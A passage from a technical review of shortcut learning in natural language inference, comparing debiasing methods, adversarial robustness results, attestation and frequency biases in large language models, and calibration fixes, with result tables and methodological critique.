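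At first, when asked for the lowest-bias items, the generator kept writing premises that negated the hypothesis with "not". Wang and colleagues therefore choose at random between low-bias markers and update the shallow model in every round, so that it stops rating a repeated pattern as unbiased.

The markers seem to matter for accuracy on HANS. BERT reaches 71.7% with them and 63.1% when the generator is trained without them, compared with 61.2% for ordinary BERT. Removing the markers barely changes MultiNLI accuracy, which falls from 85.3% to 85.2%. The extra data may therefore explain the MultiNLI gain, but they explain little of the HANS gain.

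*SMoA* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) trains directly on several adversarial sets. It freezes a model already trained on MultiNLI and inserts small trainable layers called adapters, with five at each point in the network. A gate selects two of the five for each input, so different adapters can specialise in different weaknesses. Only 3.57% of the parameters change during training. The training data are HANS's training items, MultiNLI items selected against hypothesis-only cues, and MultiNLI items selected against associations between words and labels.

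The table compares these methods for BERT base. The last column leaves out HANS.

| Training | Classifier-hard | Pattern-hard | Compositionality | Lexical | Swap | Stress | HANS | Average | Without HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Wu and colleagues) | 70.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 85.5 | 81.6 | 69.2 | 53.5 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| Generated items added | 73.1 | 76.1 | 69.1 | 86.9 | 83.1 | 70.1 | 61.8 | 74.3 | 76.4 |
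| Corpus filtered, items added | 71.7 | 77.8 | 71.1 | 89.1 | 82.3 | 69.3 | 66.9 | 75.4 | 76.9 |
| IBADR | 72.5 | 76.3 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 82.5 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 77.2 |
| Adversarial sets, whole model | 73.1 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 86.2 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 85.8 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| Adversarial sets, SMoA | 73.4 | 79.8 | 69.8 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

SMoA has the highest average, but its HANS score comes from training on items built from the same templates as the test. With HANS excluded, its average is slightly below those of the two methods that combine generated items with filtering or bias scores. All of the later methods raise this average by 1.2 to 3.0 points, a better result than any single-cue defence achieved on the earlier tests.

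The baseline in the first row also makes the other two teams' results look better, because both used it instead of their own. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues report 61.2% on HANS for their own ordinary BERT, not the baseline's 53.5%. Using that figure reduces IBADR's gain in the overall average from 5.2 points to about 4.1.

Some of these methods improve the hypothesis-only tests without obvious losses elsewhere. Filtering the corpus and adding items raises the classifier-hard score by 1.4 points and the pattern-hard score by 4.1. Wu and colleagues found both gains statistically significant across runs, though each is slightly smaller than its sampling margin. Their larger gains on other Hard sets make a real improvement more likely. Filtering still lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, whereas IBADR raises it from 83.9% to 85.2% on the matched development set.

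As on HANS and the Hard sets, the benefits are smaller for stronger models, which start with higher scores and so have less room to improve. Adding Wu and colleagues' items raises the average score across the adversarial tests by 3.1 points for BERT base, 2.3 for RoBERTa base and 0.9 for RoBERTa large. IBADR raises it by 2.1 points for BERT large, 1.5 for RoBERTa base and 0.7 for RoBERTa large.

### What each adversarial set adds

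The SMoA experiments also include models trained on one adversarial set at a time. The table gives results for RoBERTa base, trained first on MultiNLI and then on the data named in each row.

| Further training | Classifier-hard | Pattern-hard | HANS | Compositionality | Stress | Average | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 77.9 | 87.4 |
| Against hypothesis-only cues | 75.0 | 86.0 | 74.7 | 74.4 | 67.4 | 79.1 | 83.9 |
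| HANS items | 72.7 | 79.0 | 87.3 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 79.2 | 85.7 |
| Against word–label associations | 75.0 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 72.1 | 69.9 | 77.4 | 86.6 |
| Vote of these three models | 74.9 | 81.4 | 77.6 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 79.0 | 86.9 |
| All three sets, SMoA | 75.4 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 77.7 | 70.1 | 81.4 | 85.2 |

Training against hypothesis-only cues raises pattern-hard accuracy by 6.5 points but slightly lowers classifier-hard accuracy, even though both tests concern those cues. The model may have learned to avoid the labels that MultiNLI's patterns suggest, which would help on the pattern-hard set but not on SNLI items with different wording. The same training lowers accuracy by 5 points on the stress tests and 3.5 points on MultiNLI.

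The vote of three models does not repeat the success of the BERT ensemble. Its HANS score is almost 10 points below its best member's, because the other two models can outvote the one trained on HANS items. SMoA avoids this by training on all three sets at once, and it keeps most of each set's benefit. Much of this benefit comes from the data, though, since updating the whole model on the same mixture gives an average of 80.2% and one ordinary set of adapters gives 80.9%, compared with SMoA's 81.4%. Liu, Yan and colleagues do not report how much these scores vary between runs.

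They also trained SMoA on MultiNLI and the adversarial sets together from the start. It averaged 80.8% and kept MultiNLI accuracy at 87.9%, so mixing in ordinary data avoids the loss of in-distribution accuracy with a small reduction in robustness. But SMoA is slower. They found that a forward pass takes 2.7 times as long as one through the ordinary model, which is not much less than running three separate models.

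The gates suggest some specialisation. In the last layer, they mix the adapters in very similar ways for the two hypothesis-only tests (correlation 0.9), even though one test comes from photo captions and the other from MultiNLI. The mixtures for HANS and the negation stress test have a correlation of −0.23. These correlations do not show that any one adapter removes a particular cue. Showing that would require switching adapters off and testing the model again.

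### Debiased models under search attacks

All of these tests use fixed sets of examples. *Less is Better* (Wu and Gui, 2022) comes closest to testing debiased models against a search attack. Wu and Gui ran TextFooler, Jin and colleagues' synonym-substitution attack, on ordinary BERT with MultiNLI items, then gave the altered items to several debiased models. They also tested all the models on the three rounds of ANLI.

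Their own method, RISK, compresses BERT's vector for the sentence pair into a much smaller space before classification. It learns a projection matrix A by minimising

Σ ‖z − AᵀA z‖ + ‖AAᵀ − I‖²

where z is the vector for one example. The first term keeps the compressed version close to the original, and the second keeps the projection well behaved. Because the distances in the first term are not squared, unusual examples have less influence. Wu and Gui argue that this keeps the features all examples share and drops the shortcut features, which only biased examples have. That is not obvious for MultiNLI, where a shortcut may fit far more examples than it fails on. Still, RISK raised HANS accuracy from 61.2% to 71.3% without lowering MultiNLI accuracy, and without the projection term the HANS score was only 64.6%.

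| Model | TextFooler items | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 33.0% | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Product of experts | 53.8% | 25.2% | 27.5% | 31.3% |
| Learned-mixin | 54.9% | 23.6% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| Confidence regularisation, no named cue | 48.5% | 21.8% | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| RISK | 57.1% | 25.1% | 31.2% | 31.9% |

On the TextFooler items, the debiased models score 15 to 24 points higher than ordinary BERT. But the edits in those items were selected to fool ordinary BERT, so almost any other model has an advantage. Jin and colleagues' ordinary models got 49% to 68% right on SNLI items that had fooled another model, so the debiased models' 48.5% to 57.1% is about what would be expected without debiasing. A second ordinary BERT, trained from a different random starting point and tested on the same items, would have been a much better baseline.

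The ANLI results have the same problem. Workers wrote the first round's examples to fool a BERT model, which explains BERT's 0% better than any special reliance on cues does. The debiased models score around 25% on it, still below the 33% expected from guessing. In the other two rounds, all the models score below 33%, and three of the four debiased models do slightly worse than ordinary BERT in round 2.

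No published experiment appears to run a search attack directly against a debiased NLI model. Such a test would use TextFooler to search for new edits against debiased models and several ordinary ones, with the same query limit for each, and compare the results. Without that comparison, these scores provide little evidence about whether debiasing makes a model harder to attack.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that it would. In discussing why their debiased models improved less on the stress tests than on HANS, He et al. distinguish two kinds of change between training and test data. In *label shift*, a familiar feature goes with a different label, as when "nobody" appears in an entailment. In *covariate shift*, the input looks unlike the training data, as when a hypothesis ends with "and false is not true". Training against a bias-only model addresses label shift, because it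 changes how much the main model learns from the link between a cue and a label, but it does not train the model on unfamiliar inputs.

TextFooler's substitutions mostly cause covariate shift. Jin and colleagues point to a more direct remedy, adding high-quality adversarial examples to the training data. Liu and colleagues tried a crude version of this, substituting synonyms without searching for the most damaging words, but they did not test whether it helped against attacks like TextFooler.

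## The shortcut in large language models

The models in the previous sections learned hypothesis-only cues from hundreds of thousands of SNLI or MultiNLI training items. A prompted language model gets an instruction and perhaps a few solved examples, far too few to show that "nobody" usually goes with contradiction. But if its training text supports the hypothesis, as with "Google owns YouTube", it may still ignore the premise and answer "entailment".

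### Answering from memory

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) call this *attestation bias* in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on part of Levy/Holt, a dataset in which the premise and hypothesis name the same two things and differ only in the predicate. In that part, entailment holds in only one direction. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails that geysers are found there, but the reverse does not hold. Half of the 1,784 test items are entailments.

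The main experiment had three steps:

1. Show the model the hypothesis alone and ask whether it is true, false or unknown. A hypothesis that the model accepts as true counts as *attested*.
2. Replace the premise's predicate with a random one. For the hypothesis that George Bush is a politician from Texas, the premise that he was the state's governor becomes the premise that he resided there. The hypothesis stays the same but no longer follows.
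3. Give the model the new pair, after four solved examples, and record how often it still answers "entailment".

GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. In a manual check, 9.6% of the altered pairs were real entailments, which could explain part of the difference if most of them had attested hypotheses. LLaMA and PaLM were trained only to predict text, so McKenna and colleagues trace the bias to pretraining. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered the two rates only to 39.0% and 17.6%.

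They also replaced the names in both sentences, which should not affect the answer. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. The new statements were unlikely to occur in the training text with either rare or common names, so the lower score for common names suggests that the model recalls text it has memorised about familiar names, and that this interferes with the inference.

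The table compares items where attestation points to the correct label with items where it points to the wrong one. The scores summarise precision and recall on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. In the last two columns, placeholders such as "location X" replace the names.

| Model | Right label | Wrong label | Right label, names hidden | Wrong label, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
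| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

These gaps resemble those between Easy and Hard items, but the shortcut has a different origin. Judging by the sizes of the groups, a rule that answered "entailment" for every attested hypothesis would be right on only 53% to 56% of the Levy/Holt items. Since the shortcut barely helps on this dataset, rebalancing the dataset would do little to remove it.

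The effect varies between datasets. On RTE-1, an early inference benchmark with longer and more varied sentences, PaLM's score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4 when attestation pointed to the wrong label, but GPT-3.5's fell from 84.6 to 47.5. Attestation should matter even less on SNLI, because a typical hypothesis says that some unnamed man is sleeping, which a model cannot have memorized as true or false. The bias is more concerning when a model must answer from a document, such as a company's rulebook, that differs from its training data.

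### Newer models and a second shortcut

In a smaller test by McKenna and colleagues, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 85.1 when attestation suggested the right label and 67.6 when it suggested the wrong one. The best random classifier would have scored 70.3 and 62.0 in these two cases, so GPT-4's advantage over guessing shrank from 14.8 points to 5.6.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, found a larger drop for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-70B, which they prompted without solved examples. Scores fell from about 81 or 82 to about 0 when the label contradicted attestation. Their remedy uses the bias instead of removing it. A language model rewrites the premise as several similar statements that it treats as true, then answers a question about each one, and the method combines the answers. For instance, to decide whether buying a company entails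 owning it, one could ask about several real purchases. If the model answers from memory each time that the buyer owned the company, those answers are evidence for the general rule.

*Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found attestation bias in two Llama-3 models, Mistral-7B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias. Fine-tuning on counterfactual examples, in which the inference is valid but the statements need not be true, reduced it further.

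But training data of this kind can strengthen a different shortcut. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) compared how common the verbs in the premise and hypothesis are in English. In a counterfactual dataset built from entailment graphs, the hypothesis's verbs were on average almost six times as frequent as the premise's when the premise entailed the hypothesis, and less than a third as frequent when it did not. The corresponding differences in MultiNLI were only about 5%.

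They then fine-tuned four models on the counterfactual data and tested them on Levy/Holt. The table shows the area under the curve, in per cent, for items where relative frequency suggests the right label and for items where it suggests the wrong one.

| Model | Right label: before / after | Wrong label: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 / 85.2 | 61.7 / 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 73.5 / 80.8 | 65.0 / 62.2 |
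| Mistral-7B | 65.3 / 83.6 | 57.2 / 58.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 / 85.3 | 70.6 / 69.7 |

Fine-tuning made the three smaller models much better on items where the frequency rule works but hardly changed their scores on the rest. If the models had only become better at inference, their scores on both kinds of item should have risen. As with encoders, treating one shortcut can leave another in place or strengthen it.

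The frequency rule partly reflects meaning, since general verbs like "talk" tend to be more common than specific verbs that entail them, like "whisper". The rule also compares the two sentences, so a hypothesis-only model could detect only part of it.

### Fine-tuning closed models

Developers can also fine-tune a large language model on an NLI corpus, but the model may then learn the corpus's own cues. Many companies sell fine-tuning as a service without giving customers access to the model's parameters or loss. This rules out most of the methods in the earlier sections, but customers can still choose the training data.

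In *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI* (2025, later retitled *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*), Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues fine-tuned three closed-source models on 10,000 SNLI items each. They compared these models with encoders trained on the full corpus of about 550,000 items and averaged every result over five runs. They called a test set from outside SNLI "challenging" if their fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, and "standard" otherwise. DeBERTa in the table is a pretrained encoder like BERT.

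| Model | SNLI | Challenging sets | Standard sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa large | 92.6% | 42.6% | 76.9% |
| DeBERTa large | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |
| DeBERTa large, product of experts | 87.7% | 54.0% | 74.5% |
| Command R | 91.1% | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |

With less than 2% of the training data, the language models do much better on the challenging sets. But half of those sets are the three rounds of ANLI, which workers wrote to fool encoder models. GPT-4o-mini averages 59.8% on ANLI, and DeBERTa large averages 43.9%. GPT-4o-mini is slightly behind DeBERTa large on WANLI, another challenging set (60.6% to 61.6%), and on the matched MultiNLI items. It is therefore more robust on only some kinds of data.

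Product of experts appears to improve DeBERTa by 5.6 points on the challenging sets, but the whole gain comes from one set of entailments that the premise only implies. Accuracy on that set rises from 45.8% to 89.8%, while the average on the other five falls by about 2 points. The debiased model may simply answer "entailment" more readily.

Stacey and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's training data while keeping the total at 10,000 items. Their best selection method replaced 5% of the items with ones the fine-tuned model was least certain about. This raised average accuracy by 1.45 points on the challenging sets and 0.65 points on the standard sets. Most of the gain on the challenging sets came from COPA-NLI, a set about causes and effects, where accuracy rose by 7.5 points. Without COPA-NLI, the average rose by only about 0.2 points.

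Choosing items that the model got wrong did not help. The researchers examined 50 of these items and disagreed with the labels on 54% of them, compared with 24% for the most uncertain items and 4% for ordinary SNLI items. Searching for difficult examples also turns up mislabelled ones, as happened with adversarial filtering.

Replacing the same share of the data with short items written by GPT-4o-mini itself worked better on the standard sets, raising accuracy by 3.66 points. Half of this gain came from SciTail, the set of science questions, and accuracy on the challenging sets fell by 0.8 points. Longer and more complex generated items raised accuracy by 2.3 points on the standard sets and 0.3 on the challenging ones. Proebsting and Poliak found that hypotheses written by language models also contain strong cues, so the benefit may come from greater variety rather than cleaner data.

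Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini better at SNLI but worse at other NLI data. Compared with the same model without fine-tuning, given only a few solved examples, the fine-tuned model scored 7.5 points higher on SNLI, but 5.1 points lower on the challenging sets and 3.4 lower on the standard ones. Selecting uncertain items recovered less than a third of the loss on the challenging sets, while the short generated items recovered all of the loss on the standard sets.

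Hypothesis-only cues could cause some of the loss, but so could differences in how datasets define entailment. In SNLI, "The boy has one head" counts as entailed without explicit support from the premise, whereas SciTail can be stricter about background knowledge. A model that has learned SNLI's convention will lose points on SciTail even if it uses no shortcut.

### Several cues on the same item

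In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on items that combine several cues. They first gave GPT-5.1 sets of 3,000 MultiNLI items that shared one feature and had balanced labels, so the correct rate of "entailment" answers was 33.3%. The model answered "entailment" 43.1% of the time when the two sentences shared most of their words and 31.6% of the time when they shared few. Individual cues therefore still affected its answers, though less strongly than "nobody" affected DAM.

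They then built a benchmark of 6,000 items, with equal numbers of each label. Every item has five features that push models towards "entailment":

- the hypothesis is more than five words shorter than the premise
- the two sentences share more than 80% of their words
- an automatic measure rates their meanings as very similar
- one of them contains a speculative word such as "might" or "probably"
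- the premise gives a person a mostly male occupation, and the hypothesis uses "he"

Each item in a second set of 6,000 has three of these features, chosen at random. The table shows each model's accuracy on both sets with its reasoning mode off and on.

| Model | Three cues: off / on | Five cues: off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.1% / 71.4% | 53.2% / 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% / 81.7% | 54.7% / 56.2% |
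| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% / 87.9% | 55.8% / 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% / 82.3% | 61.1% / 63.4% |

Reasoning raises GPT-5.1's accuracy by 17.2 points with three cues but only 1.3 points with five. Sun and colleagues conclude that cues pointing the same way reinforce one another and that neither larger models nor longer reasoning is an efficient solution. (One of their other tables gives Qwen3 68.6% on three cues without reasoning, so its gain from reasoning is uncertain.)

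This is not mainly a test of hypothesis-only cues, because length difference, shared words, similarity, and the link between an occupation and a pronoun all depend on both sentences. Only the speculative word can appear in the hypothesis alone. A model could do badly on this test and still not be misled by "nobody" in a hypothesis, or the reverse.

The neutral items raise a more serious problem. In one, the premise is that Alex, a constable, patrols the whole city every day to record its architecture and roads. The hypothesis is "He probably patrols the entire city to document notable architectural features". The intended label is neutral because the premise does not give Alex's gender. But since the premise mentions nobody else, most readers would take "he" to mean Alex and answer "entailment". SNLI's instructions support this reading because they tie both sentences to one scene.

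In the templates, entailed and neutral items differ only on this point. Both use the same pairs of verb phrases, but the premise of an entailed item already refers to the person as "he". A model that always took "he" to be the named person and made no other mistakes would score 66.7%. Every five-cue score in the table is lower, the best by only 3.3 points.

This cannot explain all the errors, because Sun and colleagues found that models also did much worse on contradictions than on entailments. GPT-5.1 also seems to use gender stereotypes. On a separate set of items about a man, it answered "entailment" 58.9% of the time when the premise named a mostly male occupation and 36.0% when it named a mostly female one. If it had just assumed that both sentences were about the same person, the occupation should have made little difference. It answered "neutral" only 6.3% of the time in either case,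 although a third of the items had that label.

The disputed label also complicates the comparison between three and five cues. The occupation cue appears in every five-cue item but, if cues were chosen at random with equal probability, in only about 60% of the three-cue items. Some of the drop may therefore come from this cue and not from the number of cues. Asking people to label the neutral items, or replacing "he" with the person's name, would show how much of the drop it explains.

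### Correcting the label probabilities

Sun and colleagues also tried four methods that need no retraining. Two of them are *calibration* methods, which correct a prompted model's general preference for some labels. *Batch calibration* averages the probability of each label over a batch of test items, then scores each label on an individual item by

score(y | x) = log p(y | x) − log p̄(y)

where p̄(y) is the average. Suppose a model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction average probabilities of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, and gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 on one item. Dividing the item's probabilities by the averages gives 0.83, 1.67 and 1.00, so the answer changes from entailment to neutral. *Domain-context calibration* works similarly but estimates the preference by giving the model random words from the test data, which contain no real question.

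Of the two methods that do not use calibration, UniBias finds and disables parts of the network that favour particular labels, so it requires access to the model's internals. Causal-guided active learning (CAL) identifies items on which the model appears biased, derives descriptions of the biases and uses these items and descriptions to correct the model. The table gives accuracy on the five-cue items without reasoning. The last row gives results with three ordinary MultiNLI examples in the prompt and no correction.

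| Method | Qwen3-235B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 46.7% | 34.2% |
| Domain-context calibration | 53.6% | 46.9% | 39.8% |
| Batch calibration | 53.9% | 47.0% | 41.9% |
| UniBias | 53.4% | 46.5% | 38.2% |
| CAL | 54.8% | 52.2% | 38.4% |
| Three solved examples | 56.9% | 59.6% | 39.7% |

The best method improves Qwen3 by 1.6 points, and the better of the two calibration methods improves it by 0.7. Giving the two larger models three solved examples helps them more than any of the corrections. Calibration does more for Llama, the smallest model, but Llama starts barely above chance.

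Calibration should suit these items unusually well, because it applies the same correction to every item in a batch and every item here has the same five cues favouring the same label. The small gains may mean that the larger models barely distinguish the neutral items from the entailed ones, as one would expect if they resolve "he" to the person in the premise. Or the models may give one label a probability so close to 1 that the correction rarely changes the answer.

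### Hypothesis-only prompts and contaminated test sets

A direct way to look for the original shortcut is to prompt a model with the hypothesis alone. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, reports this test for two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models. Their F1 scores fell from between 76 and 88 with both sentences to between 21 and 29 with only the hypothesis, below the 33 expected from random guessing. The paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

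That conclusion is too strong, because these models had not been trained on the dataset and so had no opportunity to learn its cues. The classifiers that scored 67% on SNLI had been trained on half a million of its hypotheses. A sensible model would also probably score below chance without the premise, because it should usually answer "neutral". If the labels are balanced and F1 is averaged over them, always answering "neutral" scores about 17. Training a classifier on *SEA-NLI*'s hypotheses would test the dataset better, and running the same prompt on SNLI's hypotheses would show whether these models use the older cues.

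Contamination makes SNLI and MultiNLI less useful for testing prompted models. Their items and labels have been public for years, so a model may have been trained on them during pretraining. It may then have memorized a benchmark item and its label, whereas in attestation bias it has memorized the fact stated in the hypothesis. Memorized labels would raise accuracy on Hard items as well as Easy ones, and a smaller gap between them would look like robustness. A model could also learn the link between "nobody" and contradiction from pretraining on these datasets, without any fine-tuning.

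Ordinary accuracy gives some evidence against wholesale memorisation. GPT-4o-mini scored about 85% on SNLI before fine-tuning, and Qwen3-235B scored 86.3% on the matched MultiNLI development set without solved examples, slightly below RoBERTa base's 87.4% after training. A model that could recall most of the labels should do better. These scores do not rule out memory of some items or of the general pattern of the cues. Testing a model on new items, written in the same way as SNLI's but after the model's training ended, would separate memory from inference.

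The tests also cover different models. The attestation-bias tests include GPT-4, Llama-3 and a small DeepSeek-R1 model, but not the four systems in the reasoning comparison. The multi-cue benchmark covers GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, but mostly measures relations between sentences. None of these studies reports results for a prompted model on the classifier-hard or pattern-hard set, and none reports results for the flagship models released in the second half of 2026.
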